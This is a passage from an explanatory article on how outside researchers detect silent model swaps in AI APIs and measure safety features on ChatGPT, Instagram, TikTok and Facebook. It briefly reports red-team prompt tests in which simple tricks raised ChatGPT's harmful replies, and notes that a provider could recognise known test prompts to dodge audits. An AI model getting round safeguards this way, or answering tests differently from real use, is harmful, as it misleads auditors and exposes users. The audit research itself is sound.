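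The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against fairly subtle alterations, such as storing the model's numbers less precisely or adding a hidden watermark to its text. A harder version, which compared characters instead of tokens, always detected when one model had replaced another, except for some swaps within Meta's Llama family, which it detected only about 75% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. If all 31 had served faithful copies, the test would have flagged only one or two by chance.

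Repeating that test every hour would be expensive. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found a way to check a model with only 15 one-word replies. Their method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the token it ranks highest, but for a few prompts two tokens are so nearly tied that the answer still varies. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the answers stops appearing.

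The researchers found five such prompts and collected 50 replies to each as a reference. Later they collected three new replies to each and measured how far the mix of answers had shifted. In tests on nine small models, a randomly chosen altered model showed a larger shift than an unaltered one about 90% of the time. Over 23 days, they monitored 53 commercial services and detected lasting changes at eight. One company confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected one model's name to an entirely different model.

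Neither method is easy to use on the ChatGPT app. Outsiders have no trusted copy of ChatGPT's models, although they could compare new samples with their own earlier ones to look for changes over time. The app also doesn't let users set the temperature, so they cannot look for near-ties this way.

### Why comparisons fail

Statistical tests work best when every reply comes from the same version. Cai and colleagues tried the test from *Model Equality Testing* on mixtures of replies from an original and an altered model. When only 20% of the replies came from the altered model, the test detected it about 5% of the time, no more than its false alarm rate.

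*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for such mixtures. It scores how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it, then counts the most surprising ones, so that averaging doesn't hide a few odd replies. With 200 requests and a substitute model writing 10% of the replies, adapted versions of two earlier tests detected nothing. The new test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on services believed to be running the advertised model.

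In one of the other settings, the method never detected a 10% substitution by the previous release of the same model. That weakness matters for safety features, because a company may release a safer version that differs only slightly from the old one. The method also requires a copy of the advertised model to calculate the scores, so outsiders cannot use it on ChatGPT.

A safety router is in one respect easier to detect than random substitution, because certain kinds of message trigger it. Testers who send only emotional messages should get a higher proportion of replies from a different model. But if they send ordinary test prompts, such as the Wikipedia passages that Gao and colleagues used, they may never trigger the router. A company that wanted to hide a change could also detect well-known test prompts and answer them with the expected model.

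When a company assigns versions by user, sending more messages from one account reveals only that account's version. Testers have to compare accounts, which can differ for other reasons. ChatGPT uses memories of past conversations and personal instructions, so two people on the same version may get quite different replies. New accounts with no history are easier to compare, but the company may treat them differently from the accounts of long-standing users.

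Age estimates also make it harder to tell which version a user is getting. OpenAI's system considers the age a user gives, how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active and how they use ChatGPT. A researcher might create an account for a fictional 14-year-old and use it during office hours. If ChatGPT then replies differently to that account than to an adult's, the cause could be the age estimate, an experiment or both.

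Many researchers use the API because they can send thousands of messages through it cheaply, as Transluce did for its simulated conversations. Their findings may not apply to the chatbot app. Of the seven companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that run both a chatbot and an API, none discloses which dated version of a model the chatbot uses. The app may also have different standing instructions and safety filters. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it did not change the API, so developers could still test a model that ChatGPT's users no longer had.

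Screenshots of different answers to the same question are very weak evidence that two users have different versions of a product, because answers also vary for ordinary reasons. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, using the setting that should make replies most predictable. The services' replies never exactly matched those from the copies.

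A change that affects only some messages can also make honest users contradict each other. In August 2025, a bug at Anthropic sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, this affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of users of its coding tool, Claude Code, had at least one message misrouted, while others saw nothing wrong.

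### How many test accounts it takes

Suppose a company gives a feature to a share *p* of its users, chosen at random, and researchers create *n* test accounts. The chance that at least one account has the feature is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of users have a feature, a sample of 50 accounts has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of including at least one that has it. Researchers need about 300 accounts for a 95% chance. If a share *p* of users have the feature, the number of accounts needed for a 95% chance is about 3/*p*, because e⁻³ is close to 0.05.

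| Share of users with the feature | Chance that 50 accounts include one | Accounts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |

The same arithmetic applies to people who go without a feature. TikTok withheld its filter-bubble protection from about 10% of its US users, so 29 test accounts would probably have included at least one without it. The researchers would still have had to recognise that account, and a feed full of sad videos could have come from the account's viewing history rather than from the missing protection.

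The rarer a feature is, the harder it is to identify the accounts that have it. If three of 300 accounts have the feature, a test that detects it 77% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag two or three of them. It will also flag about 15 of the other 297, so most of the flagged accounts will be false alarms. At 250 replies per account, this first round of testing requires 75,000 replies. The researchers could retest the flagged accounts to rule out false alarms, provided the company has not moved anyone to another version in the meantime.

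These odds also assume that the company assigns test accounts to versions the same way it assigns ordinary ones, which may be false. It might limit an experiment to one country, to paying subscribers or to people who have used the product for months. It might also exclude accounts that look automated. If it excludes new accounts, a researcher could create 10,000 of them and none would get the feature.

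A platform might assign versions by device instead of by account. If researchers run 300 accounts on 10 phones, they have only 10 independent chances to find a feature given to 1% of users, and the probability of finding it falls from 95% to about 10%. So researchers who find nothing can't safely conclude that no experiment is under way.

Ordinary users don't have this problem, because they are in the experiment. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in September 2025, so a test on 1% of them would have involved about 7 million people. Only one of them needs to open the developer tools and post what they find for the test to become public, which is roughly how the safety router came to light. But people who post usually dislike the change, so their reports are a poor guide to how many users have it.

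### What a detected change leaves unexplained

A different model in the logs could result from a safety measure, a cost saving, an overloaded server or a bug. The Codex user who found GPT-5.2 could only guess that OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards were responsible. An outsider could easily have mistaken Anthropic's accidental misrouting for a deliberate test.

Asking the company may not reveal which version a user is getting. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes at seven companies that host models. When the researchers asked some companies about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details. Nebius added only that it makes changes regularly.

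OpenAI explained its safety router and used the word "safety" in its label, yet people still disagreed about its purpose. Lex concluded that OpenAI was deliberately policing users' attachment to the chatbot. The same 48 exchanges would also fit a distress detector that raised many false alarms. Some subscribers thought OpenAI was simply giving them a worse model than the one they had paid for.

An outsider also could not tell from the labels whether the router helped anyone. To measure that, they would need to know how the user's chosen model would have answered the same messages.

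## Can outsiders measure a safety feature's effect without the company's help?

To measure a safety feature's effect, outsiders need to know what would have happened without it. They can't see the company's control group, so they have to make their own comparison, such as between matched test accounts or between two countries that got the feature at different times. More simply, they can also check whether the feature does what the company says.

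A feature that passes such a check may still make nobody safer. A filter might hide every abusive reply in a test, yet protect almost no one because few teenagers switch it on. Or many teenagers might switch it on and receive the same abuse in another app.

### Trying Instagram's teen tools one by one

In September 2024, Meta announced Teen Accounts, which give teenagers on Instagram stricter settings by default. Arturo Béjar, a former safety director at Facebook, began testing the protections in March 2025. In June and July he tested them again with Cybersecurity for Democracy, an academic research lab. Fairplay, a US children's advocacy group, published the results in *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025).

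The team tested 47 of the 53 safety tools and updates listed on Meta's website. It set up accounts for a teenager, a supervising parent, and strangers trying to contact the teenager. It left the teenager's settings at their defaults and tested the account right after creating it and again two weeks later. For each tool, the team recorded the screen while acting out a situation in which the tool should have activated.

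They rated a tool red if it no longer existed or if they could get around it in less than three minutes. A yellow tool worked but had serious limitations, and a green one worked as described. They rated 30 tools red, 9 yellow and 8 green. Nine of the red tools never activated, and Meta seemed to have discontinued them. (Fairplay describes another 20 as easy to evade, which leaves one red tool unexplained.)

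Béjar told Hendrix (2025), in *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens*, that he sent a message so abusive he expected it to trigger every anti-bullying filter, but it arrived with no warning. In March, an adult account could also message a teenager who did not follow it, although Meta later seems to have fixed this. Some tools did work, including one that silences notifications at night and one that requires a parent's approval to change a child's settings.

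The groups behind this test were campaigning for stricter laws, so it matters that anyone with a phone can repeat such tests. Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, reported that the news agency got past one of Instagram's blocked search terms by slightly changing its spelling. Reuters also saw internal documents in which Meta's safety staff warned that the company had not maintained its systems for detecting eating-disorder and self-harm content. Meta said it had since fixed the search-term problems.

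Meta called the findings misleading. According to First Amendment Watch, it objected that the testers had rated many tools on what the testers wanted them to do instead of what Meta had promised. For example, the testers accepted that a tool for hiding comments works as described, but complained that it leaves the work to the person receiving the comments. The objection is fair for some of the yellow ratings, because a tool got one automatically if users had to switch it on themselves, but it is weak for tools that never activated.

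The three-minute rule is also stricter than it looks, because a tool that a determined teenager can evade may still protect the many people who never try to evade it. Twitter's prompt to reconsider an offensive reply would probably have failed the rule, since anyone could dismiss the prompt with one tap, yet the prompt reduced offensive replies by 6.4%.

Meta also said that teenagers with these protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. It gave no figures and did not say whom it had compared them with. The claim could be true even if all 30 red ratings are right, because a flawed filter can still block some content. Fairplay does not estimate how often teenagers come across harm, so its results can't confirm or refute Meta's claim.

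The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran a similar test on OpenAI's form for European users to report harmful content. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how, in September 2025, researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported 20 harmful replies from ChatGPT. Two weeks later they had received one answer, with no indication of which report it was about. If OpenAI answered half of all reports and handled each one separately, 20 reports would get one answer or none only about once in 50,000 tries. But all 20 reports came from one account on one day, so OpenAI may have treated them as a single case. The test is good evidence that the form failed this user, but weaker evidence about how often it fails others.

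### Cloned accounts on TikTok

The useful measure of a recommendation system's control is how much it changes the feed. TikTok's "Not Interested" button is supposed to reduce unwanted kinds of video. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured the button's effect by copying test accounts.

The researchers first used an account to search for a topic, such as cooking, and watch 25 of the results. They then scrolled through 200 recommended videos, watching any about cooking and skipping the rest, while recording the data that the app sent to TikTok about what the account had watched in its feed. They then sent the same data from new accounts, so that TikTok treated each one as if it had watched those videos.

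To check that this worked, they cloned one account four times. The clones' feeds contained about as many cooking videos as the original's, and far more than the feeds of three accounts with no history. Cloning does some of the work of random assignment. Because the accounts start out with the same history, later differences between them should come from what each account does next or from chance. (TikTok could also place two clones in different A/B tests, and the researchers would not know.)

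In a first experiment, two cloned accounts kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two pressed "Not Interested" after each one. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button.

Kaplan and colleagues report this as an 84% reduction because they compare the button with continuing to watch. Without the button, a person tired of cooking videos would probably skip them. Compared with skipping, the button's reduction is 11.25 percentage points, or 70%.

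They then ran a larger experiment 15 times, five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button worked better than skipping in 10 of the runs, with no clear difference in the other five. Next, some of the accounts went back to watching the topic, as a person might after a lapse. The topic came back in 11 of the 15 runs for accounts that had skipped the videos, and in 5 of the 15 for accounts that had used the button. The researchers counted a topic as back if the account saw significantly more of it than a twin account that kept rejecting it.

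The study's statistical test treats every video as a separate piece of evidence, but 400 videos came from only two accounts and each feed depends on its own history, so the true uncertainty is larger than the test implies. The button often won across 15 separate runs, which is better evidence than any single comparison.

Researchers could use the same method to test a reset tool such as TikTok's Algo Refresh, by using the tool on half of a set of clones and comparing their feeds with those of the other half. If TikTok was giving some users a version that did nothing, as New York alleges it did in 2023, a few of the clones that used the tool might show no change.

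Kaplan and colleagues' test accounts pressed the button after every video on the topic, which few people would do, and the researchers don't claim that real users would get the same results. Test accounts can show whether a feed contains fewer betting videos, but not whether anyone gambles less. The paper includes no response from TikTok.

Such audits are also fragile. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, by a team at New York University Abu Dhabi, describes a study of political videos in 2024. Every week for 27 weeks, the team reset 21 phones and created a new account on each. Only 323 of the 567 runs were usable, because phones lost their connection or TikTok identified the accounts as bots. The team still collected more than 280,000 recommended videos, and found that accounts trained on Republican content got about 11.5% more videos favouring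 their own side than accounts trained on Democratic content did. TikTok stepped up its bot detection after 11 November, and the team had to stop the study. Each account also lasted only about a week, which is too short to study a filter bubble that forms over months.

### Asking two models the same questions

Testing a chatbot is easier, because researchers can send two models the same messages. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, CCDH sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 prompts (53%) and GPT-4o to 52 (43%).

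That headline is stronger than the evidence. If CCDH had given each model its own random set of 120 prompts, the results of two equally safe models would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time, well above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

But CCDH gave both models the same prompts, so the right calculation, called McNemar's test, uses only the prompts on which the models disagreed. Let *b* be the number of prompts that only GPT-5 answered harmfully, and *c* the number that only GPT-4o did. The test statistic is

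z = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

and the result meets the usual standard if z is at least 1.96. The numerator must be 63 − 52, or 11, but press coverage of the test does not give *b* + *c*. The possible answers vary widely:

| Prompts on which the models disagreed | Only GPT-5 harmful | Only GPT-4o harmful | Chance of such a gap if the models are equally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 0 | 0.1% |
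| 31 | 21 | 10 | 5% |
| 61 | 36 | 25 | 16% |
| 115 | 63 | 52 | 30% |

The evidence against GPT-5 is fairly good if the models disagreed on 31 prompts or fewer, but weak if they disagreed on many more. CCDH could resolve this by publishing the number of prompts on which the models disagreed.

Chance cannot explain another of CCDH's results. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of its replies, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. It is less clear that this measures danger. CCDH published four ChatGPT replies from its test of the reporting form. All four end with an offer to do something more, and one offers a safer diet plan. GPT-5 may have ended most of its replies this way, whatever the subject. Such offers are not the same as encouraging suicide, though they could still be harmful in a conversation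 about it.

OpenAI replied that CCDH had used the API rather than the ChatGPT app, which has extra safeguards. It also said the test did not reflect its early October improvements, which included an updated model and parental controls. The second point is correct. CCDH tested GPT-5 before the update, so its results can't refute OpenAI's later claim that undesired replies had become 65% to 80% less common. The results do fit OpenAI's own figures, which imply that the August version of GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o.

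The point about the API is plausible but hard to check. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tried to provoke harmful replies from several chatbots through both their APIs and their apps. They succeeded in 62% of attempts through ChatGPT's API and 38% in the app. However, the app mostly used a smaller model than the one tested through the API, and sometimes a more powerful one, so they could not tell whether the app's safeguards or its choice of model caused the difference. With Google's Gemini, they succeeded slightly more often in the app (67%) than through the API (62%), so a company can't assume that its app is safer.

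Percentages from prompt tests also depend heavily on how the testers ask. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, apparently the same group under a new name. In November 2026, the center reported that 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children were harmful, and that simple tricks doubled this to 82%. A change in the prompts could easily account for the fall from 53% for GPT-5 in 2025 to 41% in 2026, so the fall is not evidence of progress.

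Outside researchers can send a chatbot the same prompts before and after a safety feature launches and compare the responses. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes a test of more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Some protections held up, such as refusing explicit sexual roleplay, while others failed or got worse.

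The testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. If alerts worked a quarter of the time, the chance of seeing none on 12 accounts would be about 3%. The test does not show whether alerts work better on accounts that a teenager has used for months.

### Do people use the feature?

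The experiments with test accounts and prompts all measure what happens when somebody uses a feature. TikTok's "Not Interested" button is in the share menu, or appears when a user presses and holds on a video, and many people may not know it exists. If the button removed 70% of unwanted videos for people who used it constantly, but only 5% of users did so, the average user would see 3.5% fewer unwanted videos.

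Researchers can partly assess a safety setting without the company's help by watching people try to find it. In *Available but Not Usable*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 11 teenagers to attempt six privacy and safety tasks on TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube while thinking aloud. They concluded that the existence of a protective setting is little evidence that teenagers can find it and benefit from it. A sample of 11 can show that a menu is confusing, but it is far too small to estimate how many teenagers use that menu.

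Meta has made such an estimate for Instagram's reporting tool. According to company figures cited by Fairplay, fewer than 1% of users report a harmful experience, and only 2% of those who report one get help. By these figures, the tool helps at most 2 in 10,000 people who have a harmful experience. Even if Meta acted on every report, it would reach fewer than 1 in 100, so making the tool easier to find could matter more than making it work better.

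Outsiders can also survey users about their experiences. In a survey reported by TIME, nearly 60% of young Instagram users who had received unwanted messages believed that some came from adults. Meta called the research deeply subjective and said it misunderstood how the safety tools work. Young people can be wrong about a stranger's age, but they know whether a message was unwanted, which no test account can show. However, such a survey lacks a comparison. Even if Teen Accounts had cut unwanted messages by half, the remaining messages could still come mostly from adults.

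### Changing the feed inside the browser

Outsiders can run a randomised experiment if they change the product themselves. They recruit volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that can alter a web page before it appears. The extension might hide some posts for a random half of the volunteers and leave the feed unchanged for the rest. The researchers keep the record of who was in each group, so they need nothing from the company.

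*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run on X without the company's participation. The researchers recruited 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. It moved these posts down the feed for some people and up for others, while control groups saw the usual order. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer among people who saw fewer of these posts and colder among those who saw more.

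The method could also show whether a safety idea helps people. Researchers could write an extension that breaks up runs of sad videos, as TikTok's filter-bubble feature was meant to do, and ask volunteers each week how they feel. But they would be testing their own version of the feature, and TikTok's might work better or worse. The volunteers would also know they were in a study, unlike the people in TikTok's holdout.

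The main obstacle is that these extensions don't work in mobile apps. Thorburn and colleagues cite estimates that apps account for more than 80% of social media use. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of TikTok's traffic is mobile. An extension also has to make its changes before the page loads, or users will notice a delay. Many platforms also try to block software that collects data from their pages.

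Sample size is another limit. Researchers might split 1,256 volunteers into two equal groups to study a bad experience that 4% of people normally have. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, they could reliably detect only a fall to below 1%. They would probably miss a fall from 4% to 3%, which a platform could measure easily.

### Difference-in-differences

When a company launches a feature in one place before another, the delay can create a natural experiment, a comparison that no researcher arranged. Suppose OpenAI launches a safer model in one country in June. Researchers send test prompts from that country and from a second country that gets the model later, both before and after the June launch.

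| Harmful replies per 1,000 prompts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the new model | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Country without it | 78 | 70 | −8 |

A before-and-after comparison would credit the new model with the whole fall of 30. But harmful replies fell by 8 even where OpenAI had not launched it, perhaps because the company had improved a filter everywhere. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

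effect = (50 − 80) − (70 − 78) = −30 + 8 = −22

The model therefore prevented an estimated 22 harmful replies per 1,000 prompts, provided the rate of harmful replies would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries. This is called the parallel trends assumption. It allows the two countries to start with different rates.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the launch, so researchers check whether the problem followed similar trends in the two countries, one with the feature and one without, in the months before it. If the trends were similar for a year, it is reasonable to assume they would have stayed similar without the launch. This assumption often fails when a company launches a feature first where a problem has just got worse, for example after a scandal. The problem might have faded anyway, and the calculation would count that decline as an effect of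 the feature.

The estimate also combines the random errors of four measurements. If each rate in the table came from 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be about 16 per 1,000, and an effect of 22 per 1,000 could easily be due to chance. Detecting an effect that size reliably would take about 4,200 prompts per country in each period, or nearly 17,000 in total. Sending identical prompts each time would reduce the number needed.

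The best-known study of a staged release on social media is about Facebook, which opened at Harvard in 2004 and spread to other American colleges one after another over the next two years. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with a long-running survey of students' health. It compared changes among students whose colleges had just got Facebook with changes among students whose colleges did not yet have it.

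After Facebook arrived at colleges, an index of poor mental health among students rose by 0.085 standard deviations, a small effect for the average student. Facebook reached more selective colleges first, and their students may have differed from others, but the method accounts for fixed differences. The estimate could still be wrong if mental health at those colleges was already worsening faster than elsewhere. The study also measured the effect of a whole product, which was very different from today's Facebook. The effect of a single safety feature would probably be smaller and harder to detect.

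Few safety features leave clear traces for outsiders to measure. Companies usually stage a release by picking users at random across a whole country, which gives them the fairest comparison but leaves outsiders with no groups to compare. Outsiders can measure the effect much better when a feature is released country by country, although this makes the company's own measurement worse. In September 2025, for example, Horwitz reported that Meta was extending Teen Accounts on Facebook to users outside the United States. If researchers had surveyed American and foreign teenagers about unwanted messages before and after the extension, they could have estimated its effect without Meta's data.

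Thorburn and colleagues caution that natural experiments are never quite as convincing as real ones. Still, of the methods discussed here, only natural experiments and browser extensions can show whether a feature makes people safer.

| Method | Does the feature work when someone tries it? | Do people use it? | Are people safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying each tool | Yes, for the accounts and dates tested | No | No |
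| Cloned test accounts | Yes, including how much the feed changes | No | No |
| Prompt tests | Yes, for the prompts and interface tested | No | No |
| Watching people look for a setting | Partly | Whether they can find it | No |
| User surveys | No | Yes, if people remember accurately | Not without a comparison |
| Browser extensions | Only for the researchers' own version | No | Yes, for common outcomes among volunteers using a browser |
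| Difference-in-differences | Yes, if the outcome comes from test prompts | No | Yes, if the outcome comes from real people and trends were parallel |

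## Can researchers who work with the company rely on the comparison it gives them?

Academics who work with a platform can get random assignment inside the real app and data on what each group saw, which other outsiders lack. The largest project of this kind studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Its random assignment worked, but partway through, Meta (then called Facebook) changed the feed that the control group was using, and the first papers did not mention the change.

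### How the academics and Meta divided the work

In early 2020, Facebook's researchers proposed the project to Social Science One, an organisation that helps academics get data from the company. Two professors on its committees, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues. In its announcement, Facebook (2020) promised not to restrict the academics' questions or conclusions.

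The supplement to *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the project, describes how the work was funded and divided. Meta paid for the research. The academics took no money for it, though nine of the 17 declared research grants from Meta for other work. Meta recruited most of the participants and collected the data from its apps, while NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys. Meta's staff wrote the code that turned raw records into tables. The academics reviewed the code, watched analyses through screen sharing and, when possible, reran them on Meta's secure system with anonymised data.

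The team registered its hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, so nobody could later pick the most flattering of many outcomes. Academics had the final say over every paper, and Meta could demand changes only to protect privacy or meet its legal obligations. These are strong protections against a company burying or rewriting a result, but they did not oblige Meta to keep its product the same during the experiment.

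### What the chronological feed changed

Facebook's algorithm normally decides which posts appear at the top of the feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when the newest posts come first instead. In August 2020, Meta placed survey invitations at the top of people's feeds. Participants agreed to take five surveys and share data on their activity. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen part of a sample of about 23,000 Facebook users got the chronological feed. The rest kept the algorithmic feed as the control group. A parallel experiment covered Instagram.

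People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of their feed from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher than in the control group, while uncivil content fell by almost half. A source counted as untrustworthy if fact-checkers working with Meta had rated at least two of its posts false. But the surveys showed no significant change in how divided people were on political issues, how they felt about the other party, or how much they knew about politics.

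Meta's president of global affairs wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023) that the project's first four papers added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. The journal *Science*, which had published three of the papers, objected to Meta's interpretation.

### Sixty-three emergency measures

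On 22 September 2020, two days before the experiment began, Clegg told USA Today that the company had contingency plans for the election but would not discuss them. The plans consisted of 63 "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of potentially harmful posts. Descriptions of only 12 are public, according to *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024). They come from a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee investigating the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

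González-Bailón and colleagues used the memo and press reports to reconstruct when some of the measures were in force:

| Measure | Began in 2020 | Ended in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the spread of links to unfamiliar websites | 9 October | 10 December |
| Rank probable hate speech and graphic violence lower | 20 October | 3 December |
| Rank posts with keywords about voter fraud lower | 5 November | 30 November |
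| Rank low-quality news lower and high-quality news higher | 7 November | 10 December |

Facebook brought back the last three in January, after the attack. The control group's feed therefore changed during the three-month experiment and at least partly changed back. The ranking measures should have affected this group far more than the other group, whose feed put the newest posts first and so had no ranking to adjust.

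### How much less untrustworthy news people saw

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect of the measures in another Meta dataset, which records how often Facebook users viewed widely shared links. They covered more than a thousand news sources and treated a source as untrustworthy if Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets, rated its factual reporting as mixed or worse.

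The share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% on 3 November and stayed lower until 8 March 2021, so the drop covered the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Ratings from NewsGuard, a similar service, gave similar results. The critics approved of the measures themselves. In a University College Dublin announcement, the letter's senior author, Przemyslaw Grabowicz, applauds Facebook for adopting the stricter feed.

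It is less certain that the measures caused the whole drop. This is a before-and-after comparison, and the election also changed what people posted and read. Bagchi and colleagues note that false claims about the election may have surged in those weeks, in which case the measures' effect was larger than 24%. The drop also lasted through the winter, although all four measures in the table had ended by 10 December. Measures that Meta has not described may have stayed in force, or people may have lost interest in some of the less reliable outlets after the election.

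In their main paper, González-Bailón and colleagues found a different pattern after the election when they tracked widely shared posts that fact-checkers had rated false. Views of these posts fell from about 50 million a day in July to almost none just before the election, then jumped the day after it. They fell again in late November and rose in December, as Facebook ended the measures. Most of these posts originated with individual users, whereas Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites. This difference may explain why only one dataset shows a clear rebound. González-Bailón and colleagues consider changes in moderation the simplest explanation for their pattern, but say they can't give a definitive one without a complete record of what Facebook did.

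### A valid comparison with an unusual feed

Let C be the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, A the share in the ordinary algorithmic feed, and B the share in the algorithmic feed with the emergency measures. While the measures were in force, the experiment estimated C − B. Anyone who wants to know what Facebook's algorithm usually does needs C − A. The two differ by the effect of the measures:

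C − B = (C − A) + (A − B)

The estimate of C − B is sound, because Meta assigned people to the two feeds at random and both groups lived through the same election. But nobody in the experiment had the ordinary feed in the weeks after the election, so researchers can't estimate A from those weeks' data, however many people took part.

The drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured gives a rough idea of how much this matters. They report the original finding as 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the control group's average was 59.1. Suppose the control group's share was *x* for the first 40 days and 24% lower for the other 51. Then

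(40*x* + 51 × 0.76*x*) / 91 = 59.1

and *x* is about 68. By this estimate, the ordinary algorithm showed about 32% less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, instead of 41%. If the measures had been fully in force from the first day, the figure would be 22%. To account for the entire difference, they would have had to cut untrustworthy content by about 73% from 3 November on.

The two papers define untrustworthy content differently, so these figures are only approximate. The calculation also ignores interference between the two groups. People with the chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through the algorithmic one, so the measures probably reduced untrustworthy content in both feeds, and the correction should be smaller than calculated. Still, it seems likely that the algorithm would have had an advantage without the measures, though a smaller one.

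The measures' effect on the findings about attitudes is less clear. If untrustworthy posts make people more polarised, the measures widened the gap between the groups and should have made an effect easier to detect. But if the ordinary algorithm polarises people mainly by promoting angry posts, the measures may have reduced those posts in the control group's feed enough to hide the harm.

The same measures may have weakened another of the project's experiments. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, reported that removing posts from untrustworthy sources cut people's exposure to them by about 70% but had no measurable effect on their attitudes. The control group's feed had more untrustworthy content, so the measures made the two groups' feeds more alike. The treatment was already mild, removing only about three of the 250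 posts a Facebook user saw each day, according to a critique published by the University of Technology Sydney.

### What survives the criticism

According to Jackson, the study's authors stood by their results and said they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had warned in their paper that comparing the algorithm with another kind of feed might have given different results, but had not disclosed there that the algorithm itself changed during the experiment. Alongside the criticism, *Science* published an editorial, Thorp and Vinson (2024), *Context matters in social media*. Thorp, the journal's editor-in-chief, said that no correction was warranted but that people who cited the paper needed to know of the concerns.

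Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions during the study, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Three months later, González-Bailón and colleagues wrote that the academics had asked Meta for more details of the emergency measures but had not received them. Meta said it withheld the details because bad actors could exploit them and the measures might work less well in future. Both accounts could be true if Meta told the academics that the measures existed but not exactly what they did.

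Meta's reason is a good one for keeping keyword lists and thresholds from the public, but a weak one for keeping start and end dates from academics who were working under contract with the company and handling sensitive data. The academics could also have told readers more. According to *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique of industry influence on such research, none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the measures, even though Clegg had mentioned the contingency plans in a newspaper before the experiment began.

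The experiment remains good evidence that, during one three-month period, replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed raised exposure to untrustworthy sources and did not detectably change people's attitudes. It is much weaker evidence about Facebook in an ordinary month, and weaker still about social media in general. In a 2023 experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues found that moving people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed shifted their opinions in a conservative direction within seven weeks, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Political Effects of Twitter’s Feed Algorithm*.

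The experiment also could not show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials on individuals are poorly suited to outcomes that arise from people influencing one another, such as the polarisation of a whole society. Repeating the research would help, but Munger's *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* (2025) argues that platforms change too quickly for that. For example, Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in April 2025, so nobody can now repeat the experiment on untrustworthy sources there.

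### "Independence by permission"

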